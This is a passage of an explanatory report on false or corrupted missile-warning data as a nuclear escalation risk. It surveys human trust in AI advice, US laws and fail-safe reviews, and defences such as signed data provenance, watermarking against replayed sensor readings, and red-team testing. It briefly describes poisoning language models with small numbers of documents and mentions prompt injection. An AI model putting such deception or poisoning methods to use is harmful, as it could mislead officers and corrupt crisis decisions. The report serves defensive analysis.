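The aircraft experiments provide some evidence of such indiscriminate caution. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. But the researchers had set the accuracy of both at random, so the description didn't indicate which advice was right. Cadets who ignored the less tested adviser avoided some errors but also missed some corrections. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that pathologists were similarly reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether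 or not the advice was correct.

Kahn and colleagues give a much more dramatic figure, classifying 44.4% of the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice as rejections of correct advice and only 3.9% as cases where cadets followed wrong advice. The 44.4% is probably too high. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so the cadets would have had to reject almost nine in ten correct recommendations, even though they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly by themselves. The count seems to include many cadets whose first answer already agreed with the AI, so they had no reason to switch. The experiment does not establish that rejecting correct advice is more common than following wrong advice.

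Real crews have both relied too heavily on automated systems and wrongly rejected their output. Horowitz and Kahn mention two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the automated systems of Patriot air-defence missiles, and crews' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

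The second case shows that distrusting a machine does not always lead to restraint. If officers reject a true warning of a missile attack, their country may lose the chance to launch its land-based missiles, but it could still retaliate from submarines at sea. Rejecting an accurate all-clear could be more dangerous. If the officers who dismissed the false alarm of November 1979 had learned that someone might be tampering with the satellite data, they would have had less reason to trust it when it showed no launches.

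## How far laws, reviews and international commitments cover data integrity

Officers who can't tell which reports to reject depend on other people to keep false data out of the system. Whether data integrity attacks are the least well-addressed escalation risk depends partly on that work. Much of it is secret, but outsiders can read the laws, the mandates of official reviews and the statements governments make to each other to check whether they cover false warning data or only other dangers.

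### The fail-safe reviews of 1992 and 2022

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive check of nuclear weapons and related systems for risks of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, found public evidence of only two such reviews among the nine nuclear-armed states, both American.

A committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, carried out the earlier review between 1990 and 1992. Its clearest result was the addition of electronic locks, which open only with a code, to the nuclear missiles on American submarines. The Navy finished adding them in 1996 or 1997, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI)'s *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). NTI also found a public statement indicating that the Pentagon had clarified procedures for launch-order messages. Both changes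 concern orders sent to the weapons. Little is public about what the committee recommended for the rest of the command system, and large parts of its report are still classified.

The committee also studied devices that could destroy a missile after launch. Nobody can recall a launched ballistic missile, so such a device would be one of the few ways to undo a launch caused by false data, provided someone found the error while the missile was still in flight. However, an attacker could forge a destruct command to disable a genuine retaliation. As with the command system, NTI found little public information on what the committee recommended or whether the Pentagon acted on it.

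Congress ordered a second review in the defence authorisation act for 2022, the yearly law that sets American defence policy. The act cited threats that had arisen in the "cyber, space, and information warfare domains" over three decades as the reason for the new review. The Pentagon announced that the review would cover integrated tactical warning/attack assessment systems, which combine the satellite and radar data. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* lists mistaken use "through false warning of an attack" among the dangers the review was meant to reduce.

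This review covers corrupted warning data more clearly than any other American measure. The reviewers probably considered deliberate corruption, since Congress gave cyber and information warfare as reasons for the review, but they could in principle have looked only at accidental false warnings, such as those caused by a faulty chip.

The review's findings are secret, so the public does not know whether the reviewers found weaknesses in the warning data or whether anyone has fixed them. Accounts differ on whether Congress has heard the results. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that it had not, while NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* states that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. NTI is probably better informed, since it worked with Congress to get the review ordered, and the briefing may have come after Berghofer wrote.

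The review also ended before some developments that make corrupted data more worrying. In 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit was not yet asking companies for software to merge live sensor data with intelligence reports, and the false report about the Chinese ship came two years later. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), senior director Isabelle Williams calls for a new generation of reviews. She thinks AI may undermine assumptions behind the older reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

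Other countries may do similar work under other names. France's defence code sets out a system of government control that separates the people who secure nuclear weapons from those who would carry out an order to use them, and the government reports to parliament on it. Britain has a secretive group whose job appears to include monitoring the vulnerability of the systems and infrastructure behind its deterrent. Berghofer found that British ministers had addressed nuclear safety and security in Parliament only once in recent years, in answer to a question. She assumes that both countries have strong safeguards, but her descriptions don't establish whether either checks its warning data for deliberate corruption.

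In February 2026 the European Leadership Network (2026) published an appeal to all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, including against false warning. There is a proposal for the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to commit jointly to fail-safe reviews, but they have not yet done so. Approaching the other four nuclear-armed states is diplomatically difficult because it must not appear to recognise them as having the same status, according to a meeting summary by NTI (2026).

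### What American law requires

The U.S. Code's *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system* (2021) requires the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess at least once a year whether the nuclear command system could "operate through" a cyberattack by Russia, China or another potential threat. Each must also state how confident they are in the deterrent against a top-tier attacker. A separate law required the Pentagon to produce a plan, with a schedule and resources, for acting on the first assessment's findings.

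The phrase "operate through" fits a destructive attack better than a data integrity attack. A warning centre that displayed nonexistent missiles without interruption would, in one sense, have operated through the attack. A careful commander would still want to know whether the data was accurate before expressing confidence in the deterrent. The law allows this but doesn't require anyone to report on false data separately. In the 2021 edition of the code, the yearly assessments end on 31 December 2027.

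The main American law on AI and nuclear weapons is *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defence authorisation act for 2025. It sets a US policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three ways AI could do so: by affecting how the weapons work, by affecting how communications from command authorities are validated, or by weakening the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision.

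All of these concern the weapons or what happens after a president has decided. The list leaves out incoming warning data, and "integrity" refers to the safeguards, not the information. Elsewhere, the section mentions early-warning networks as something AI could help secure. Congress added that particular care is necessary so that AI doesn't make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. That could be read as covering corrupted warning data, but it is an opinion of Congress and sets no test or deadline.

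Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* supports the narrower reading. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, describes the policy as allowing AI in early warning while leaving the final authorisation to humans. That leaves a gap in early warning, where false data could do the most harm.

The act for 2026 addresses corruption much more directly, but not nuclear weapons. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide security policy for AI by mid-June 2026. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that a language model reads. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect them "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The department had to report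 remaining gaps to Congress by 31 August. A companion provision, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, covers the security of AI systems that the Pentagon buys and lists data poisoning and adversarial tampering among the risks.

These two sections apply across the department, so they would cover AI in missile warning. But they protect AI systems, and much of the danger does not involve AI. They would not cover the equipment that sent out false missile counts in June 1980, for example. They also cannot guarantee that a well-protected model receives true information, since an adversary may be able to mislead a sensor without touching the software.

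Two less prominent provisions could help with testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a new team that will write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including their security. The act also requires the defense secretary to give Congress a certification before abolishing certain red teams, which test systems by attacking them. Red teams are among the few groups that might deliberately feed a system falsified data to test it before a real attack.

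Congress has been far more specific about nuclear hardware. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists notable nuclear provisions in the same act, including a permanent minimum of 400 deployed land-based missiles, earlier deployment of a sea-launched cruise missile, and a requirement for the Air Force to set out the new bomber's costs in six-month steps. The list doesn't mention AI or the accuracy of warning data. The act may still address them, since the list covers only highlights, but it gives some indication of Congress's priorities.

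### Bills that would go further

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026, comes closer to addressing data integrity. It would ban the use of AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions, including decisions on nuclear weapons. Because the ban covers "informing", it would keep people involved in producing the warning as well as in acting on it.

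The bill would also require that operators receive prompt feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data a system is using, that the system resist spoofing, and that testers check how easily an adversary could manipulate it. But these rules apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to choose targets or recommend courses of action. A missile-warning system is not a weapon, so the bill would probably require human involvement in its use but not these data checks.

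Two days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence authorisation act for 2027. It would set standards for human judgment and for testing, and create a central store of reports on incidents involving autonomous weapons and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Such a store could be useful for data integrity if it covered intelligence software, because several minor errors with one cause are easier to recognise when they are collected in one place. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill's framework is built around human judgment and responsibility, and that the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to *NDAA advances on party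 lines with nuclear amendments attached* (Salem, 2026).

### What states have promised each other

The best-known international commitment is the US-China statement of November 2024 on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked it to the American law on human control. Both cover the decision itself but not the information it is based on.

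In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It is broader than the US-China statement because it concerns the command system as well as the launch decision. But its central demand is again human control, and General Assembly resolutions do not bind states.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that multilateral discussions of AI and nuclear forces have centred on commitments to human control, but that states don't share a definition of it. One government might mean that a person must approve each action, and another that a person can intervene. States have also raised concerns about whether AI is accurate and reliable enough for nuclear command. The paper gives corrupted training data as an example of what could go wrong, so ignorance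 of the problem doesn't explain the lack of a commitment on it.

The 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, between the United States and the Soviet Union, deals with tampering much more directly. It requires each side to notify the other immediately if it detects signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or related communications that could create a risk of nuclear war. That duty would cover a data integrity attack only once it was discovered, and it applies only between Washington and Moscow.

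A channel for AI incidents between the United States and China would have the same limitation. Washington announced one on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. It could be valuable in a case like that of the Chinese ship, where one government might need to explain quickly that its forces had moved because of a mistaken report. But the government could explain this only after someone had recognised that the report was mistaken.

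The most practical text on false data is *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency and other American agencies published in May 2025 with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers poisoned data and the supply chains through which organisations obtain data, and it advises them to record where data came from and check that nobody has altered it. Its intended readers include the owners of national security systems, but it is advice and was not written for nuclear warning.

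| Measure | What it requires or promises | Does it reach corrupted inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet agreement, 1971 | Each side reports signs of interference with its warning systems | Yes, once someone detects the interference |
| Yearly US cyber assessment | Two commanders judge whether nuclear command could operate through a cyberattack | Possibly, but it does not require a finding on false data |
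| US fail-safe review, ordered in the act for 2022 | Independent review of nuclear weapons, command and warning systems | Yes, but its findings are secret |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Section 1638, act for 2025 | AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards or human action | Not explicitly |
| *AI Data Security*, 2025 | Advice on protecting the data that AI systems use | Yes, but it is voluntary |
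| UN resolution, 2025 | Human control over nuclear command systems that use AI | Indirectly at most, and it is not binding |
| Sections 1512 and 1513, act for 2026 | Security policy and purchasing rules for military AI | Yes for AI systems, with no specific rule for nuclear warning |
| Schiff's bill, 2026 | A human in actions that inform or execute presidential decisions; data checks for AI weapons | Partly, if it becomes law |
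| US-China incident channel, 2026 | A way to communicate about AI incidents | Only after someone notices the incident |

### When the human sees false information

Most of the political effort has gone into making sure that a human decides whether to launch, which might do little to protect against falsified data. If someone falsified the satellite data in Blair's scenario, everyone could follow the procedure correctly until the missiles left their silos. Because humans would have made every decision and the order would be genuine, the launch would comply with the US-China statement and probably with Section 1638.

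Williams makes the related argument that it is unclear what meaningful human control would consist of if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened the time for a decision so much that they have to rely on it. The experiments with doctors partly support her argument, since doctors who remained fully in charge of a diagnosis still followed wrong advice.

Human control still helps protect against false data. A machine with authority to launch, given the same satellite data as Petrov, might have fired in September 1983. People can also draw on knowledge that never enters the warning system, as Odom did when he doubted a radar report in 1978. A pledge that AI will not launch weapons removes the most direct way for corrupted data to start a nuclear war.

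The officers of November 1979 avoided being misled because they had a separate line to the satellites and took a minute to check it, not because they had the authority to decide. A person in charge can guard against false data only if they have an independent source and enough time to check it, and a promise of human control doesn't guarantee either.

### How other nuclear risks compare

Governments have built stronger protection against some other dangers than against corrupted data. Coded locks stop people without the code from using a weapon, and two-person rules prevent anyone from carrying out certain steps alone. These measures work even if nobody suspects the person trying to get around them, while many defences against corrupted data work only if someone notices that something is wrong.

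Protection against destruction is also mature. Armed forces harden equipment against blast and electromagnetic pulse, and keep backup command posts and communication links. Engineers can test a backup by switching off the main system. Testing whether a crew would recognise a convincing deception is harder, because the testers have to invent the deception, and an enemy may invent a better one.

There are many promises about AI launch authority, but little that anyone can verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with nuclear arms control. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside, which they did by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off. No comparable measurement could show an inspector how another country's AI system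 will behave in a crisis.

| Risk | Main protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use | Coded locks, two-person rules, authentication codes | They do not stop an authorised order based on false data |
| Destruction of command posts or links | Hardening, spare sites, several communication routes | A large enough attack might still overwhelm them |
| AI launching weapons by itself | Pledges of human control | No shared definition and no way to verify compliance |
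| Corrupted warning data | Two kinds of sensor, cybersecurity, fail-safe reviews | Most measures depend on detection, and the results of reviews are secret |
| Conventional attacks on shared systems | Fear of escalation, threats of retaliation | None of the laws or commitments above restricts such attacks |

On this comparison, corrupted data is less well covered than unauthorised use or destruction. It is harder to argue that corrupted data is less well covered than AI launch authority. A pledge on AI launch authority is a clear public commitment, but commanders have for decades used a working safeguard against false data, dual phenomenology, which checks warnings against two kinds of sensor. It can fail if an attacker corrupts both kinds.

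### Neglected, or just secret?

A lack of public evidence that anyone is working on the problem is only weak evidence of neglect, because such work may be secret. A government that discovered a way to falsify its own warning data would have every reason to fix the flaw quietly. The yearly cyber assessments go to Congress's defence committees, and the fail-safe reviewers had access to classified information.

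Public silence about work on data integrity is weak evidence either way, because secrecy would explain it whether the work is thorough, poor or nonexistent. The 1992 review is mildly discouraging, because the submarine locks became public knowledge within a few years, while information on improvements to the command system is still scarce. The improvements may have been more sensitive, or there may have been fewer of them.

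Defenders of current policy can also argue that data integrity does not need a separate law. Integrity is one of the three properties that computer security protects, so any serious programme to secure nuclear networks should cover it, whether or not the statute uses the word. This is a good answer to the complaint that Section 1638 omits it. A general rule covering every military AI system may even be better than one specific to nuclear warning, since false data can start in an ordinary intelligence tool.

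However, ordinary cybersecurity, like signed messages, can show that nobody altered the data but not that the data is true. If an adversary openly published a false report and an analyst's chatbot copied it accurately, the report would pass these checks. The rules on prompt injection and data poisoning cover some such cases. For the rest, somebody has to compare the information with an independent source, and the public laws don't specify how much independent evidence a president should have before a nuclear decision.

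The word "least" is the weakest part of the claim. Schneider calls attacks on data the most likely and therefore most dangerous cyber operations, but a risk can be the most dangerous and also receive the most attention. Williams argues that governments lack safety and security frameworks for AI throughout their nuclear systems, and corrupted data is only one part of that problem. Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control is unprepared for military AI in general, including systems that escalate a conflict without any tampering. None of them compares data integrity with every other escalation risk and finds it the least well addressed.

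Conventional attacks on systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces are at least as strong a candidate for the least well-addressed escalation risk, and Acton says armed forces already plan for them. A government can look for false data in its own networks without negotiation or a treaty, which the European Leadership Network cites as an argument for stronger national safeguards. Protecting a shared radar or satellite would require restraint from an opponent that expected to gain by attacking it during a war.

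## Defences against corrupted data

A government can build most defences against corrupted data by itself. Afina, Inverarity and Unal (2020), in *Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO's Command, Control and Communication Systems*, list five areas to protect: software and networks, data integrity, hardware, access, and security awareness and design. They also warn that "false confidence and false stress are equally problematic". Most checks involve a trade-off between the two, because a stricter check rejects more false warnings but usually rejects more true ones too.

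### Proving where data came from

A record of origin applies digital signatures at every step of a report's route. The satellite signs its raw data, the ground station signs its own report and attaches the satellite's signed data, and each later step does the same. If a missile appears in the final report but not in the satellite's data, someone can trace it to the step where it was added.

Signatures take little computing power and are well tested, since banks and software companies rely on them daily. Adding them to old military equipment is harder, and somebody has to manage the secret keys for every satellite, radar and command post. An attacker who steals a key, or alters the data before the equipment signs it, can produce a false report with a valid signature. Records of origin for combined intelligence are less mature. Participants in the crisis game run by Wehsener and colleagues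 wanted common standards for tools that prove where data came from.

A one-way link is hardware that can carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If such a link carried data from a radar to a command network, an intruder in the network could not use it to reach the radar. Industrial plants already use one-way links. The links do not stop false data travelling in the permitted direction, and the receiver cannot send a request for missing data. Engineers also cannot update the radar through the link, so they may carry updates in by hand, which could bring in malware. Contractors probably carried Stuxnet into Natanz this way.

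### Sensors that fail differently

Extra sensors help only if an attacker cannot corrupt them all at once, so a government would need different suppliers, software and processing centres for each set. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider describes two options for sensors and command posts. Building several that overlap is safest but costs the most. Strengthening the defences of a few is cheaper, but she calls it a risky bet because it is hard to prove that the defenders will keep attackers out.

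Separate systems also need separate maintenance and training, and they will sometimes produce conflicting data even when neither has been attacked. Lindsay notes that modern information technology has already made nuclear command systems significantly more complex. A second processing centre adds to that complexity, and an unexpected interaction between computers may have caused the false alarm of November 1979. The systems may also be less separate than they look, since two suppliers can buy the same chip.

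Schneider also recommends preparing for manual operation, so that a damaged system loses its functions gradually. For instance, an officer who doubted a screen could telephone the radar site and ask what its operators were seeing. That would be slow, but an attacker who had altered the data link would not necessarily control the telephone.

### A test signal that exposes a recording

Stuxnet deceived the staff at Natanz by showing them recorded readings. Operators can detect such recordings with a technique called watermarking, in which they secretly make small random changes to the commands sent to a machine. Genuine readings reflect those changes, but a recording made earlier does not.

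Suppose a motor normally runs at 1,000 revolutions per minute, and the operator secretly varies its speed four times:

| Secret change | Genuine reading | Replayed reading |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1,002 | 1,001 |
| −1 | 999 | 1,002 |
| −2 | 998 | 999 |
| +1 | 1,001 | 998 |

Both sets of readings look normal and contain the same kinds of small variation. To tell them apart, the operator multiplies each secret change by the reading's difference from 1,000 and averages the results. The average is 2.5 for the genuine readings and 0 for the replayed ones, which means the replayed readings have no relation to the secret changes. In practice, readings are noisy, so a detector needs more than four of them.

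Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, tried the method on a wheeled Segway robot following a path. In the harder of two attacks, they replaced all of the robot's feedback with readings from a simulated robot. Three standard detectors, which relied on residuals alone, raised an alarm in 0–3% of time steps, which was below their intended false-alarm rate. The detector with a test signal raised an alarm in 95–100% of time steps.

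The test signal increased the robot's average position error from 2.6 to 5.1 centimetres, but Porter and colleagues did not think this hindered the task. False alarms would be a bigger problem in a warning centre. The researchers set their detectors to raise false alarms in 1% to 5% of time steps, and even 1% would mean 864 false alarms a day in a system that checked its data every second. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but could slow detection.

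*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) reduces this drawback by keeping the signal weak until the detector finds signs of an attack. The paper reports that the method quickly detected replayed readings in tests on an emulated machine-tool controller and a small physical motor. However, it needs tuning for each process and does not yet include automatic recovery after an alarm. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) mentions a trial of the underlying method on a real self-driving vehicle and notes that it is designed only to detect attacks. Operators would still have to find out what the true readings were.

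If engineers at Natanz had made small secret changes to the gas flow, the changes would not have appeared in the 21-second recording that Stuxnet replayed. But Stuxnet was inside the controllers, where it could have detected the changes and perhaps imitated them. The engineers would have needed separate equipment to make the changes and check the readings.

A warning satellite controls nothing, so its operators cannot test its data by varying commands. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) describes an alternative in which the sender adds a signal to the sensor's data before transmission and the receiver removes it before use. This can reveal old data replayed over the link, but not false data from the sensor itself. Technicians could in principle check the satellite by lighting a hot source on the ground at a secret time and seeing whether it appears in the data.

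Such a test would be most useful against an attacker who replays recorded data of an empty sky to hide a launch. It would not expose false missiles added to a live feed, because the rest of the feed would still contain the test signal. It would also put artificial events into a warning system, which is roughly how the alarm of November 1979 began.

### Clean training data and deliberate lies

To protect against data poisoning, developers can train an AI model only on data from known sources, limit who may change the labels, and keep dated copies of the data. It would not be enough for most of the data to be trustworthy, because 250 poisoned documents corrupted even the largest language model that Souly and colleagues tested. But a strict rule that all data must come from known sources would exclude commercial language models trained on the public web, including many of the most capable ones.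 Dated copies let developers return to an earlier version if they know when the corruption began, but retraining would probably take too long to help in a crisis.

Testers can also feed the system false data. They might delete real tracks, plant a false intelligence report or make one sensor contradict the others, then count how often the software notices. This could reveal weaknesses that an ordinary accuracy test misses. Wehsener and colleagues found too few AI red teams to do this work, and suggested that the existing ones share what they learn. They also put safety research at less than 1% of US federal spending on AI in 2023. One technical participant called red teams an admission that formal verification will always fall short. Even a system that passes a red team's tests has resisted only the attacks the team thought of.

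If the software still makes a mistake, officers are more likely to notice it when they can see each sensor's data beside the AI's summary. The direct satellite lines served this purpose in 1979. They are the best historical evidence for any defence in this section, although no adversary was trying to corrupt them. Keeping raw data available requires extra communication capacity and people who can interpret the data. Those people may lose that skill if the summary is nearly always right.

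It also matters what officers think the summary is for. A technical expert in the crisis game distinguished between using an algorithm to suggest a hypothesis and using it to verify one. If the software reports a possible launch, officers who use it to suggest hypotheses have an idea to check against the sensors, while officers who use it for verification treat the launch as confirmed. Technical participants generally found it easier to defend using an algorithm to suggest hypotheses.

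### Judging first, practising and refusing

Officers could also record their own assessment of the sensor data before the software shows its answer. The experiments with cadets, pathologists and radiologists suggest that this might reduce the influence of wrong advice. But officers who have committed to an answer may also resist the software when it is right. On Blair's timeline, warning teams have three minutes between the first detection and their report, so a 30-second assessment would use a sixth of that time.

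Drills with false data would give crews practice at stopping a procedure instead of completing it. The drills should also include convincing simulations of real attacks, or crews could pass by rejecting all the data. The organisers would need simulators isolated from the live system to avoid repeating the false alarm of November 1979 and to keep practice orders from reaching real forces.

Good results in a few drills would not prove much. A crew that missed 14% of deceptions would still have about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row. The crew's own side would also have invented the deceptions, so even a long series of successes might not predict how the crew would perform against an enemy.

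Operators who recognise false data also need the authority to disregard it. In June 1980, the duty controller at Strategic Air Command (SAC) ordered crews to start their engines after NORAD had said it saw no missiles. A rule allowing a named officer to declare a feed untrustworthy could prevent such a response, but the officer might block a true warning. An attacker could also fake evidence of a break-in to make the officer reject a sound feed.

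The voting rule makes a large difference. Suppose each of three officers recognises a false warning 60% of the time and wrongly rejects a true one 5% of the time, and that their errors are independent:

| Who can reject a warning | False warnings stopped | True warnings blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, acting alone | 60% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 14% |
| Two of three | 65% | 0.7% |
| All three | 22% | 0.01% |

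These percentages are invented, but they show that letting any one officer veto a warning stops the most false warnings while also blocking many true ones. Requiring two of three officers to agree stops more false warnings than relying on one officer, and blocks fewer true ones. This advantage would shrink if the officers all saw the same misleading screen, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Consulting each other would also take time.

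A narrower veto would do less harm if used wrongly. An officer might be allowed to reject one feed but not the whole system, and the rejection would expire unless someone else renewed it. If the officer wrongly rejected satellite data showing a real attack, the radars could still detect it several minutes later.

### More time to decide

Participants in the crisis game thought that any AI added to nuclear command should give leaders more time to check for false alarms and deliberate deception. A change in nuclear posture could give them much more time. Leaders have only seven minutes in Blair's timeline because incoming warheads might destroy American land-based missiles in their silos. If leaders were prepared to lose those missiles and retaliate from submarines, they could wait to see whether any warheads arrived before deciding. If none did, they would know the warning was false.

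This is the only defence described here that could work against a fake attack even if every sensor were corrupted and every officer believed the data. It would also give an attacker less reason to hide a real attack, because destroying the silos would not prevent retaliation.

Waiting instead of launching on warning has strategic drawbacks. Supporters of launch on warning argue that the threat of a prompt launch deters an enemy from attacking the silos. Waiting also requires leaders to trust that they, their communications and the submarines would survive, and it is less attractive to a country without a secure force at sea. Britain's submarines are usually at several days' notice to fire, which shows that a nuclear-armed state can operate without a thirty-minute deadline. But Britain has no land-based missiles to lose, so its experience doesn't settle whether the United States should do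 the same.

A president could also keep the ability to launch on warning without planning to depend on it. This change would be easier to make, but it would protect against false data only if the president actually waited. Other countries could not reliably tell whether the plans had changed.

### Hotlines and shared launch data

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) presents proposals from talks between non-governmental American and Russian experts. It recommends using the two countries' "cyber hotline" more readily, ideally within hours of a suspected incident. That could be fast enough if someone found malware in a nuclear network, but on Blair's timeline a president facing a missile warning has about seven minutes to decide. The report adds that existing channels between risk-reduction centres are not designed to survive a nuclear crisis, and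 calls for secure links between the leaders.

Even an instant call would provide limited evidence, because a government that had launched missiles might deny it, just as a falsely accused one would. The line would be more useful for explaining an alert that the other side had already seen, such as the one in 1979, when fighters and command aircraft took off.

Information exchanged in advance depends less on what either side says in a crisis. Officers with a list of planned launches could compare it with what their sensors detected. In March 1980, advance notice of the Soviet exercise near the Kuril Islands might have prevented some of the alarm. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi propose a ballistic missile notification agreement between the United States, Russia and China.

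In June 2000, the American and Russian presidents agreed to a more ambitious measure, a joint centre in Moscow where staff from both countries would work around the clock, exchanging data from their warning systems. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, more than a decade of work produced no tangible result. Disputes over taxes and liability held up the project, as did Russian concerns about American missile defence. The two countries' presidents tried to revive it in 2009, but that also failed.

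A virtual centre might avoid some of the disputes over a physical building, and China could join it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests starting with a shared database of launch information that is already public and official. Such a database would also be a new target. Someone could make a real attack look like a scheduled test by adding a false notice, or make a test look more threatening by deleting a genuine one.

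### Pledges not to interfere

The experts first propose that the United States and Russia refrain from interfering with each other's nuclear weapons, command systems and warning systems. The commitment would also rule out spying inside those networks, which a victim could mistake for preparation for an attack. Each government could begin with a pledge of its own. To make the promise meaningful, they would need to clarify which systems it covered, which is difficult when the same satellite serves nuclear and conventional forces.

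The experts accept that reliable verification may be "very difficult, or even impossible". A country cannot prove that it has no malware in another's network. An opponent that reported finding some might reveal secrets about the network, and investigators would still have to establish who put it there. Finding nothing would prove little, because the best malware is hard to detect. The experts recommend research into monitoring, but they think political commitments are worthwhile even without strict verification.

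A pledge between two countries would not bind a third, and it could make a third country's intrusion more dangerous. If the victim wrongly blamed the other signatory, it might conclude that the signatory had broken its promise in preparation for war.

The pledge would also require both sides to give up intelligence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative considers this a small loss because such spying would probably not yield decisive information. Intelligence agencies may disagree. The United States thought it worthwhile to run a programme, Canopy Wing, that looked for ways into an opponent's command system.

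The experts also proposed that any cyber operation that could disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent should require approval from the same officials who can order nuclear use, which in the United States would mean the president. This rule would be useful even without verification. It would prevent an intelligence agency from creating a nuclear risk without the president's knowledge, although the president could still approve the operation.

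The experts also want both countries to stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, but they allow a possible exception for attacks that severely affect nuclear command or warning systems. That exception might deter such attacks, but it would also leave nuclear retaliation available when leaders had the most reason to doubt their information.

Similar work with China is at an earlier stage. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite et al., 2021) compiles unclassified information to help China and the United States begin discussing cyber threats to nuclear command.

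### A false track and every layer of defence

Suppose that during a crisis with Russia, an attacker takes control of an American ground station that turns satellite data into reports. The attacker adds four nonexistent missiles to a report. AI software combines the report with a planted intelligence document about Russian launch preparations and issues one high-confidence alert. Some command posts also receive the satellite data directly, as they did in 1979.

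| Defence | What happens to the false track | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the station's report | The station signs the report after the attacker has altered it | Misses it |
| One-way link | The report travels in the permitted direction | Misses it |
| Test signal | The live satellite data still contains the signal | Misses it |
| Record of origin | The four missiles are absent from the satellite's own signed data | Catches it if somebody compares the two |
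| Clean training data | The AI model works as designed, but on a false report | Misses it |
| Earlier tests with false data | Developers may have set the software to flag launches that only one route reports | May catch it |
| Raw sensor view | The direct satellite line shows no launches | Catches it if an officer looks |
| Judging first | The officer has already recorded that the direct line shows nothing | Makes the AI's alert easier to resist |
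| Authority to reject a feed | The officer declares the station's reports untrustworthy | Stops the alert if others accept the decision in time |
| Radar | Ten to fifteen minutes after the supposed launch, the radars find no missiles | Catches it if the president waits for the radars |
| Hotline | Moscow denies launching anything | Adds little evidence |
| Posture that allows waiting | No warheads arrive after thirty minutes | Catches it |
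| Non-interference pledge | The attacker has broken the pledge or never made one | Misses it |

There are several chances to catch the false track, but they are not all independent. If four independent checks each caught 70% of false tracks, fewer than 1% would get past all of them. But here the raw view, the officer's first judgement and the decision to reject the feed all rely on the direct satellite line, so an attacker who also corrupted that line could defeat all three. The radars and the option of waiting would then matter much more.

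The early checks must also all fit into the same three minutes before the warning teams report. Software could compare the signed records almost instantly, but an officer would need time to read the raw data, record a judgement and persuade a colleague. If a government bought every defence but kept the same deadline, its crews might skip some of the checks.

If the attacker used the station to delete four real missiles instead of adding false ones, the direct satellite line would show launches that the official report did not. Officers would again have two conflicting feeds, but this time the alarming one would be correct. A crew whose drills had mostly featured invented attacks might reject it.
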